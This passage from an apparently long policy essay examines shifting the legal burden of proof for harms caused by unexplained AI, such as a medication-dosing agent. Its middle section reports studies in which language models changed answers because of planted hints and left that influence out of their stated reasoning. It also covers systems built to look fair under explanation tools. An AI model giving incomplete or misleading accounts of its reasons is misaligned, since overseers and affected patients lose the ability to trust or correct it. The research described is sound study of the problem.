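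These studies all measure how much liability or regulation companies faced. The proposal for unexplained AI would change only who bears the burden of persuasion, and none of the studies isolates the effect of that change.

### The replies

Supporters can answer that the rule amounts to a ban only if it requires a mechanistic explanation or near certainty, since developers could meet a lower standard with behavioural evidence. Keeping a system out of settings that its tests don't cover still means losing the benefits of using it there, and the board should count that loss in *B*.

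A heavier burden can also increase sales. A hospital may hesitate to buy an agent if it expects to pay for the agent's mistakes, and it may buy more readily if the developer has to prove to an independent board that the agent is safe. Galasso and Luo cite research finding that stricter quality requirements for coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, encouraged adoption by reducing doubts about quality. But if the extra sales always covered the cost of a generous guarantee, developers would offer one without any law. Developers may still need a law when buyers can't tell a reliable guarantee from one offered by a company that would go bankrupt after its first large claim.

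The hospital and the developer agree on the agent's price, but the patient, who has no part in the sale, suffers any injury. If the agent stays on the market only because injured patients can't prove their claims, its sales overstate its value, and society may lose little when it leaves the market.

But developers don't receive all the benefits of their systems either. Suppose an agent prevents $10 million of harm to patients each year and causes $3 million, while its developer earns $2 million in profit before claims. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 million a year and withdraw the agent unless hospitals agreed to pay more. Patients as a group would then suffer $7 million more harm each year. Geistfeld's "perfection tax" is a related worry about safety measures.

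Shifting the burden of persuasion can also make a developer pay for harm it did not cause. Suppose a court remains undecided on 100 claims for $100,000 each, and defects in the agent actually caused half the injuries. Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays nothing, which is $5 million too little. If it has the burden, it pays $10 million, which is $5 million too much. If defects caused only ten of the injuries, the ordinary rule would undercharge the developer by $1 million and the shifted burden would overcharge it by $9 million. The deterrence objection is therefore much stronger where most undecided claims are likely to be false. A condition like the one in *Danfoss*, which requires some evidence of harm before the burden shifts, would exclude many of those claims.

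### Small firms and open-weight models

Testing costs about the same no matter how many customers a developer has. If a safety case for a medication agent costs $2 million, a company that sells to 1,000 hospitals spends $2,000 per hospital, while one that sells to ten spends $200,000 per hospital, even though its agent may be just as safe.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, has proposed applying frontier AI rules to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. This would protect small firms from rules meant for the most powerful systems. The proposal does not address specialised medical tools, so it would not help a small firm that makes one, and exempting that firm because of its size would be unfair to the patients who depend on its tool. A public body could reduce small firms' disadvantage by running shared tests, and rules graded by risk would spare firms whose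 products can do little harm.

Open-weight models are a harder problem. Howard would regulate the deployment of models in working systems, but not the release of their weights. In the medication case, whoever connected a downloaded model to a pump would have to show that the combination was safe. That is sensible for hospitals and companies that obey the law, and the original developer could hardly test every pump. But someone who downloads a model to attack the electric grid won't submit a safety case first, and the developer can't take the weights back.

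A regulator could instead ask the developer to show that the model lacks the most dangerous abilities even after someone has removed its safeguards. The developer can test this by retraining the model as an attacker would, without having to predict every version that strangers might make. Less capable models could pass, but a very capable one might fail however carefully its developer had trained it. For such models, the rule would amount to a ban on releasing the weights. Deciding whether that ban is justified would require weighing the harm a downloaded model could do against the value of letting everyone use and change it.

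## Whether the rule would reward superficial explanations or deliberate ignorance

Opponents also object that the rule would change what developers say about their systems without making the systems safer. A developer could avoid the burden of proof with any explanation that a court or board accepts. For example, two companies' medication agents might each order a tenfold overdose. The first company admits that it can't explain the order, so it must prove its agent safe. The second blames an outdated test result in the patient's file, which sounds reasonable, so the burden stays with the patient. If that explanation is wrong, the rule has rewarded the less honest or less careful company.

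The rule could encourage superficial explanations even if nobody lies, because engineers under pressure to find a cause may stop at the first plausible one and believe it. How much this objection matters depends on how often plausible explanations are false and whether reviewers can tell.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Some early tools for explaining image-recognition systems highlighted the parts of a picture that seemed to matter. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* cites a 2018 finding that such tools highlighted similar parts even for networks that nobody had trained, so the highlights were poor evidence of what a network had learned. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company could describe an unfair model with simpler rules that matched most of its decisions but looked fair, a practice they called "fairwashing". In 2020, Slack and colleagues built deliberately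 biased systems that looked unbiased when examined with two popular explanation tools.

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary words. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When training had rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

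Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints stating that the model had chosen the same answer before.

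These rates are not very stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 75% in Young's experiment, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. Judging the same cases with a second automated method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. But the reasoning was not reliably complete by any of these measures.

In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers that a user would read. One OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that an acknowledgement almost never appears in the answer alone. A patient who received only an agent's final explanation of a dose might therefore miss a reason that the developer could read in the agent's logs.

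Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such experiments count incomplete explanations as false. Any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. They found that a model's written reasoning often affected its answer even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They also had small models explain each answer many times, and counted how often at least one explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this happened for nearly 90% of one model's answers within 16 attempts.

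That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a court normally gets one explanation. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the answers, generating more explanations hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But if an employer's software rejected an applicant because of her age, and its explanation mentioned only a lack of experience, that explanation would mislead her even if she did lack experience.

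### The Nimrod safety case

People can also produce safety documents that look adequate but are not. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), examined the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

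Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces part of Haddon-Cave's summary, in which he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, though he considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise.

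The Nimrod was not opaque in the way a neural network is. Engineers could have traced how a fire might start, so a rule that shifted the burden only for unexplainable systems would not have applied to it. Its safety case failed because the people who prepared it already believed the aircraft was safe and were not seriously looking for reasons to doubt it.

In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement issued that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six principles for better safety cases: they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". These principles make it harder to hide a weak argument in a long document, but a short one can also miss the key danger.

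### Documents written by AI

Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that a good safety case no longer shows even that its writers understood the system, because AI tools can now produce safety arguments that look coherent although no person understands the system, the evidence or the remaining risks. Before such tools, people could hardly have written a good safety case without understanding the system.

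Bloomfield, a specialist in safety cases, borrows two ideas to explain why people may not notice. The first, from research on programming with AI, is "epistemic debt", which builds up when a team's software gains capabilities but the team doesn't learn enough about it to correct it later. The second, from psychology, is the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something in detail until they are asked to explain it step by step. A reviewer who reads a fluent safety case may feel that she understands the medication agent until she has to explain why the pump would stop an overdose.

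The evidence on epistemic debt comes from programming, as Bloomfield acknowledges, so nobody yet knows how badly AI-written safety cases affect decisions. AI could also help a reviewer by finding contradictions she would miss. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) also warns that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence as well as write the argument, and that systems may change too fast for people to keep the argument up to date. It recommends recording which evidence came from AI, which assumptions have changed and what would make the argument invalid. A board could then at least see which test results no person had read.

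### The incentive not to look

A developer can also avoid trouble by never finding out what its system does wrong. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains how lawsuits encourage this. A company that tests its product can cite the tests as proof of reasonable care. But the same tests may help a claimant prove that the product caused her injury, and may show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Fear of bad publicity also discourages testing. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI because American developers have no regulator comparable to those for cars and chemicals, which can demand tests or investigate dangers.

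Rane calls a related problem the "foreseeability paradox". Negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary people can't easily foresee what an AI system will do, because it may have learned something very different from what a person would learn. One well-known image classifier, for example, seemed to recognise wolves but was actually recognising snow. The developer is best placed to discover such flaws but has little incentive to look for them, since a danger that nobody has investigated is easier to call unforeseeable.

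A developer also takes some legal risk by not testing. In a lawsuit that blames ChatGPT for a suicide, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Whether a developer is better off testing depends on whether testing or not testing creates the greater legal risk.

#### A study that raises liability

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a medication agent has a hidden fault. If the fault exists, it injured ten patients last year, each with a claim worth $1 million, and will injure ten more next year. A study costing $100,000 would reveal the fault, and the developer could then fix it immediately at almost no cost. If patients have to prove a defect, they win 10% of their cases without the study and 90% with it.

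If the developer doesn't run the study, it should expect to pay

20% × 20 patients × 10% × $1 million = $400,000

If it does, it prevents next year's injuries, but last year's patients can now prove their claims:

20% × 10 patients × 90% × $1 million = $1.8 million

Looking for the fault would reduce the expected harm to patients by $2 million. But it would cost the developer $1.9 million, including the study, which is $1.5 million more than not looking. Courts can penalise a company for destroying records, but that penalty wouldn't apply to a developer that never ran the study, because it would have no study records to destroy.

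The result changes if the developer has the burden of persuasion. Assume that patients then win 90% of cases, with or without a study, because the developer can't prove its agent was sound.

| Who must persuade the court | Developer's expected cost if it doesn't look | Developer's expected cost if it looks |
|---|---|---|
| The patient must prove a defect | $0.4 million | $1.9 million |
| The developer must disprove a defect | $3.6 million | $1.9 million |

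Doing the study now saves the developer $1.7 million. The study will most likely find no fault, and the developer could use that result against claims from patients whom the agent did not harm. On these figures, contrary to the objection, shifting the burden of persuasion makes ignorance more expensive than doing the study.

Punitive damages could restore the developer's incentive not to look for the fault if finding it added, on average, more than $8.5 million to the total punitive damages it had to pay. The punitive award against Tesla in *Benavides* was far larger. A developer that fixed the fault immediately after finding it would be unlikely to face such an award, but a jury might not believe that it had acted promptly.

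Ramakrishnan's discussion of strict liability gives another reason for caution. Claimants must still prove causation under strict liability, so companies still have a reason not to create evidence about it. For example, a developer that gives customers access to a model through its own servers can log how they use it. If it lets anyone download the model, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Under a negligence rule, a court could at least hold that choosing the riskier form of release was careless, a deterrent that strict liability removes.

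The same problem would arise if a rule made developers disprove a defect but left patients to prove causation. In the case where the agent made small daily changes to a patient's dose while her health declined, the developer would still have a reason not to study whether such changes harm patients.

### Judging explanations by their predictions

Reviewers can reject many superficial explanations by testing whether they help predict a system's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models this way. For example, a model read a description of a man in his forties with chest pain, said whether he had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other AI models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it.

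Mayne and colleagues score an explanation by the share of wrong predictions it corrects:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 33%. Explanations that made every prediction right would score 100%, and those that made predictions worse would score below zero.

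Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%, so every one of them gave explanations that were useful on average. They also explained themselves better than other models did, even more capable ones. This suggests that a model has some information about its own workings that an outsider lacks, which is a good reason not to dismiss self-explanations altogether.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve into the men. A court that had seen only the first answer would have read a neutral principle, with no sign that sex affected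 the choice. Sex and race were not usually the main source of misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, for example, changes in education and occupation were a larger source.

Some explanations state what would have changed the result, as the European Court of Justice suggested a credit agency might do. These are especially easy to test, because reviewers can change the data and run the system again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models, and Young found almost none in his experiment, so a hospital can't assume that a larger model will explain itself better.

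A court could use this method on the company that blamed an outdated test result for its agent's overdose. The company would first commit to its explanation. Independent reviewers would then choose a hundred similar files, add or remove an outdated result in each, and check whether the agent's doses changed as the explanation implied. The reviewers would choose the files because the company could pick ones that supported its explanation.

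If the agent gives the right dose in every rerun, as in the original medication case, reviewers have no failure to predict, so they cannot confirm any explanation of the failure. A sensible rule would then assign the burden as if no explanation had been given. Prediction tests, like other tests, can also miss the rare error that matters most.

### Hostile review and protection for candid research

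Outside reviewers can look for weaknesses that a developer would prefer not to find, as the team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case did. But hiring an outsider is not enough, since the flawed Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser. Reviewers need to try to prove the system unsafe, and to have access to the evidence and freedom from the developer's control.

Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions in several ways, for example by publishing detailed analyses of the system's behaviour or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of its real uses. None of these requires a mechanistic explanation. Rane overstates the need for the proposal by claiming that the makers of the main closed models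 publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. DeepMind published its safety case, and Anthropic has published assessments of its models' misconduct. But developers choose what to publish, and the proposal would give them more reason to disclose.

Legislators could also protect developers that investigate honestly by keeping their studies out of court. In the example of the hidden fault, suppose patients had the burden of proof but could not use the study as evidence. Last year's ten patients would win only 10% of their cases. The developer would expect to pay $300,000 if it investigated, including the cost of the study, and $400,000 if it didn't. It would have a small incentive to investigate, and next year's patients would be safer. But if there was a fault, last year's patients would lose $8 million in expected compensation because they could not use the best evidence.

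It would be fairer to protect the developer only from punitive damages, and only if it reported the fault and fixed it promptly. Patients could still use the study to claim compensation. That protection works best when the developer has the burden of persuasion. If patients have it, the developer in the example still saves $1.5 million by not looking for the fault, even without punitive damages. Rane suggests safe harbours (protection from liability) for developers that are unusually open about dangers, but only in extraordinary or low-risk cases. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules will solve the problem and wants the government or credibly neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

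### Testing what the decision-maker understands

Even a truthful explanation is of little use to a board that doesn't understand it. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, proposed a way to examine the person who approves a system as well as the documents. That person has to understand four things:

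- the justification for thinking the system safe;
- the system and the setting in which it will operate;
- the decision, including what would follow if it were wrong;
- why this is the right decision to be making, compared with the alternatives.

The last of these affects all the others. The chair of a hospital board might fully understand the question of whether to let the medication agent control every pump, but never ask whether it could start by suggesting doses to nurses.

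One of the method's two documents is an "Understanding Basis", which experts write to extend an ordinary safety case. They check that its argument is coherent and that evidence supports its claims. They also list its simplifications and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision, an idea Bloomfield takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They then compare the case with outside knowledge and explain any surprises. To catch arguments that are too neat, they ask whether the case omits awkward facts, plays down disagreement between experts, or works only because it draws the system's boundary too narrowly.

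The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement" claiming that she understands enough to make this decision. She has to demonstrate five capabilities for each of the four subjects. The questions here apply those capabilities to the safety case for the medication agent.

| Capability | What she must be able to do | A question for the chair of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Why do simulated orders tell us anything about our wards? |
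| Explain | Put the argument into her own words | How would you describe the remaining risk to a patient's family? |
| Predict | Say how the case would change if circumstances did | What happens to the estimated error rate if we admit children? |
| Challenge | Find plausible reasons the case might fail | Could the agent and the pump fail on the same orders? |
| Revise | Say what would have to change to support the decision | What else would we need if nurses could switch off the dose limit? |

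Barrett and colleagues suggest deliberately demanding tests. The person being tested might have to turn part of the formal argument into a clear story, defend the case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a convincing piece of AI-written analysis. She can rely on experts for parts she can't reconstruct herself, but she must label those parts, know what role they play in the case, and justify her trust in whoever wrote them.

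The chair also keeps a register of what she does not understand. For each entry she records how far she understands it (not at all, only its role, partly or fully) and whether her decision depends on understanding it. She might have no idea how the agent's neurons compute a dose, but that gap is acceptable if her decision rests on trials that cover everything the agent will do. If her decision depends on understanding why the simulated patients resemble the hospital's own, and she doesn't, she must learn more, give good reasons for relying on somebody who does understand, or refuse to decide. She also notes any unease about the case, which prompts a search for its cause.

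The experts and the decision-maker pass the two documents back and forth until they have dealt with the gaps, and they may change the system or even the decision in the process. The decision-maker then concludes that her understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient, and leaves a record that an auditor can inspect.

#### What the trial covered

A team of four, supported by a leader and Bloomfield, tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company called RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' software. Team members played the experts and the decision-maker.

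The team first tried to build on DeepMind's safety case, but it relied on Google's oversight and covered only severe harm, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. They therefore limited the agent to product development and added controls. Instead of deciding whether to deploy it, they considered the less risky decision of whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. When they compared their case with British government guidance on insider threats, they noticed dangers they had missed, such as the agent helping a malicious employee. When they wrote the personal statements, they had to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped write the underlying case.

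The trial left the most important part untested. The team devised tests for all five capabilities and all four subjects but never gave them to a decision-maker, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands a safety case from someone coached by colleagues to give good answers. The team also had no evidence for the new controls to assess, so they couldn't say how much confidence the finished case deserved. The trial had no comparison group working with an ordinary safety case, and the method's inventor took part. A second exercise applied the method only in outline, to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity.

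Large organisations may find the method difficult to use. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers, but they leave open what would justify this trust. In a hospital, the chain might end with an AI tool that summarised test results nobody had read. The personal statement could also become a formality if its author chose the questions or had an AI system write the answers. An outside examiner who asked unexpected questions in person would make both of these harder to do.

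The method also complicates the burden of proof because it tests the board, not the developer. If the chair doesn't understand a sound safety case, the developer has not persuaded her and would lose under a strict rule. That is reasonable if the developer wrote the case badly, but if the chair lacks the training to follow it, the hospital should find a better-qualified decision-maker before rejecting the agent.

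## Narrower rules and alternatives

Both objections are strongest against a rule that moves the whole burden of proof whenever a developer can't explain its system. A legislature can write a narrower rule by specifying what triggers the shift, who then bears the burden, on which issue, and what discharges it. In *Danfoss*, an opaque pay system combined with a pay gap triggered the shift, and the employer could discharge its burden by justifying the gap.

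The designs below all put the burden on the developer, since the hospital usually knows less about the system. They differ on the other three points.

| Design | Trigger | Issue | What discharges the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death, lasting injury or a very large loss | Defect | Proof that the system was as safe as people may expect |
| Missing records | Lost logs or no proper investigation | Whatever the records would have helped to settle | Proof on that issue from other evidence |
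| Production only | A plausible claim | Defect | Enough evidence for a court to find no defect |
| Audit safe harbour | No current independent audit | Defect | A passed audit, or proof that there was no defect |
| Foreseeable harm | The system causes a foreseeable kind of harm | Care and design | Proof of adequate care and of no reasonable safer design |
| Closed development | Somebody reports a harm and the developer keeps its practices secret | Causation | Proof that the model did not cause the harm |

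### Limiting the shift to severe harm

The argument for this limit is that a board should be quicker to refuse a system whose errors could kill people. After a harm, the argument is weaker, because the severity of an injury is weak evidence that the product was defective. Suppose the medication agent orders the same tenfold overdose for two patients. A nurse notices one overdose in time, and that patient gets only a bruise, while the other has a serious bleed. The agent made the same error twice, but only the patient with the bleed would benefit from the shift. A severity threshold also leaves out small harms that add up. An agent that overcharged 100,000 patients by $50 each would cost them $5 million without triggering the rule.

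Much depends on where the threshold is set. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, whose "critical harms" include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. One patient's bleed would fall far below that threshold. The bill also uses its threshold for the opposite purpose, to shield developers from lawsuits over critical harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Victims of the worst accidents could then find it harder to get compensation than a patient with a single overdose. Anthropic backed an opposing bill (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026).

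Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a similar line in October. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that people must accept some bad uses of AI but should not accept "catastrophic risks". Deciding which risks to tolerate does not settle who pays for the harm. A country could accept occasional overdoses in exchange for better care and still make the developer compensate each patient harmed.

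### Shifting the burden for missing records

A developer can avoid this shift by keeping records and investigating, both of which are within its power. This rule would go further than American law on lost evidence, because the patient would not have to prove that the developer meant to deprive her of the evidence. The rule resembles Europe's pay transparency rules, under which an employer that breaks its duty to disclose must disprove discrimination.

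The law would have to specify which records to keep. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each of which passes on 5,000 numbers for every word fragment, and each number takes up two bytes. Saving them all would take 600 kilobytes per fragment. An order involving 2,000 fragments would take 1.2 gigabytes, and a ward that places 1,000 orders a day would need 1.2 terabytes daily. The developer could instead save the inputs, the exact version of the model and the random choices it made, which might take up a few kilobytes. With the same hardware and software, engineers could then repeat the faulty run and examine it. Requiring only this smaller record would cost developers very little, and it would have been useful in the medication case, where every rerun gave the right dose.

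The main objection is that this rule doesn't help patients in the hardest cases. If a developer saved everything it reasonably could, studied the model's internals and still found nothing, the burden of proof would stay on the patient, who would lose. The definition of "proper investigation" would also have to change as interpretability improved, or developers would keep running 2026 tests long after better ones existed.

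### Moving the burden of production only

Requiring developers to produce evidence is the mildest of these rules, and US Senate negotiators considered something like it in September 2026. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government would have to involve the federal courts to block a release. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports a version in which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

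A developer that must answer such a request carries a burden of production. If the government then had to persuade a judge before it could stop the release, the government would still carry the burden of persuasion, and a judge who remained in doubt would allow the release.

This kind of rule is easy for careful developers to follow, and it gives patients and officials evidence they could not otherwise get. But it wouldn't help the patient in the medication case, because the developer could meet the burden with its test records.

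### A safe harbour for audited developers

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the German law professor Hacker proposes safe harbours for AI, defined by numbers as far as possible. Hacker argues that they would encourage innovation and make the law more certain. A numerical safe harbour for the medication agent might require fewer than one tenfold overdose per million orders in an audited test. The developer would know whether the agent qualified before selling it.

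The weakest safe harbour only spares a developer that passes an audit from punitive damages. A stronger one returns the burden of persuasion to the patient, and the strongest bars her claim. The more protection the audit gives, the more patients depend on the auditor. Suppose five agents in a hundred are dangerous and auditors catch four of them. Patients injured by the fifth then face a developer protected by a certificate its agent should not have received. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will also tend to prefer a lenient one.

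Congress has also considered requiring audits without offering this reward. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to submit to third-party audits or face penalties. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards. Such a duty gives the public some of the benefit of a safe harbour and takes nothing away from injured patients, but it gives developers less reason to do more than the minimum.

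### Foreseeable kinds of harm

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), published on 30 October, makes a proposal that relies on what developers could foresee. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, starts from the fact that people choose the goal of every machine learning system before it learns anything. Other people then choose its training data, its users and its safeguards. He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker chooses how to weight the die but not which side comes up.

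Hilbert would have courts presume that a system was defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. His example is a chatbot, deployed as a health service, that answers a neutral question with dangerous medical misinformation. Anyone could have seen that such answers were likely, even though nobody can trace this one to a particular setting in the model. Hilbert requires the claimant to show first that the system caused harm, whereas Hiller and Sewell would presume a malfunction if the system is opaque and the stakes are high.

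The presumption is vulnerable because nearly any harm is foreseeable if described broadly enough. "The agent orders a wrong dose" is obviously foreseeable, but "the agent orders ten times the dose after reading a correct prescription, then gets it right in thousands of reruns" is not. A court could judge foreseeability by the hazards listed in the developer's safety case, but that would give developers a reason to list fewer. Hilbert grades responsibility by what a party knew or should have known, so a court could also count the hazards that a competent developer would have listed.

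The developer might also find the presumption very hard to rebut, because somebody can almost always think of a slightly safer design, such as one that requires two nurses to approve every dose. Judges would have to read "reasonable" as excluding designs whose drawbacks outweigh the added safety, and decide where that line falls.

Hilbert allows a warning to shift some responsibility from the designer to the user. For the medication agent, a warning might shift some responsibility to the hospital. But the patient never saw the warning, and she should not lose her compensation because the developer gave it to the hospital.

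### Developers that stay closed

*The Conscience Fallacy* proposes that closed developers must disprove reported harms, while registered developers face a recognised standard. This shifts the burden of proof on causation. The paper argues that a model's judgment comes from the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs, wrote its principles and set its test thresholds, and that a closed developer hides those people's decisions.

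This rule is fairer than one that treats every unexplained system alike, because it penalises developers for choosing secrecy and not for ignorance they often didn't choose. But registration doesn't make a model easier to explain, and a registered developer might understand its agent no better than a closed developer does.

The larger difficulty is that a report of harm is weak grounds for shifting the burden. Suppose a closed developer receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which 50 are correct, and it can disprove 80% of the false ones. It would pay for the 50 injuries its model caused and for 190 that it did not. A condition like the one in *Danfoss* would help here too.

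### Strict liability

Strict liability avoids some of these problems by removing the question of fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and liability for failing to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute about AI agents. Even with strict liability, the injured person still loses under ordinary product liability law if the court can't decide whether there was a defect. Hacker therefore called the European Union's proposed product rules only "supposedly strict".

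In his own proposal, Hacker distinguishes systems that should never harm anyone from those that can't avoid harming some people. He would apply "truly strict liability" to high-risk systems of the first kind, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. A credit-scoring system has to turn some people down, and nobody could offer the service if the developer had to compensate every rejected applicant. For systems like this, he would use rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, which let the developer defend a justified rejection.

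Truly strict liability would make an explanation almost irrelevant in the medication case. The patient would only have to show that the agent's order injured her. The developer would gain nothing by offering a superficial explanation or by avoiding studying the fault, at least when causation was clear.

Hacker's line is hard to draw in medicine, however. Blood thinners sometimes cause bleeding at the correct dose, and a developer that paid for every bleed would be paying for the drug's risks as well as its agent's mistakes. So someone must decide whether the dose was wrong, which is easy when the agent departs from a written prescription but difficult when it sets the dose itself. Some medical systems will also harm people however well they work, such as one that allocates intensive care beds when there are more patients than beds.

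Other proposals put strict liability on whoever operates the model. The online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would hold a company that runs another firm's model on its own hardware responsible for what the model does. The post predicts that this would make companies invest in interpretability. It would also extend the rule to criminal liability, which is harder to defend because a criminal conviction expresses blame, whereas an order to pay medical bills need not.

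Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The host of a model and its user might then be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. This would help a patient whose hospital and developer blamed each other. The "ultrahazardous" label fits OpenAI's test of an advanced model with few safeguards, which led to several breaches, much better than a dosing agent that makes fewer errors than the staff.

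### Insurance and compensation funds

A patient who wins a lawsuit against a bankrupt developer gets nothing. Compulsory insurance solves that problem without changing who wins the case. An insurer that expects to pay claims also has a reason to inspect the agent and charge more for a dangerous one, although it will struggle to price a new system with no claims history.

A pooled fund can pay people who could not win in court. Hilbert describes two American models. Nuclear operators must all contribute to a common insurance pool, and an excise tax on every dose of vaccine pays for vaccine injuries. In some cases, the vaccine scheme presumes causation unless rebutted. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A separate scheme for people exposed to radiation pays once it is as likely as not that the exposure caused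 the illness.

For medication agents, the levy could be small. Suppose hospitals place 200 million orders a year through these agents, and one in 200,000 is a tenfold overdose, for a total of 1,000 overdoses. If pumps and nurses stop 950 of them, and each of the other 50 causes an injury for which the fund pays $600,000, the fund needs $30 million a year, or 15 cents per order.

But a flat levy weakens the incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose ten developers of equal size pay $3 million each, and one of them could prevent all five of its yearly injuries by spending $1 million on better checks. If it paid for its own injuries, it would save $3 million, for a net gain of $2 million. Under the flat levy, all ten developers would share the $3 million saving, so its own contribution would fall by only $300,000 and it would lose $700,000 by preventing the injuries. The fund could charge each developer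 according to its own injury record, but this would bring back some of the disputes about what caused the injuries. Hilbert would keep fault-based lawsuits alongside any fund.

Hilbert also borrows from American law on cleaning up polluted land. Each company that contributed to the harm would be liable for a share unless it showed otherwise, so the patient would not have to work out how much of her injury came from the model, the pump or the hospital's settings.

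### Proposals in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. Hawley defended the bill at a hearing the next day, after reports that AI agents had broken into company and government systems. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he said that an agent is a product, and that its makers should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room.

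Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, joined him. Murphy's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, promises to make developers put safety first "or face prison time". Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as covering hacking incidents, so it would not cover the medication case.

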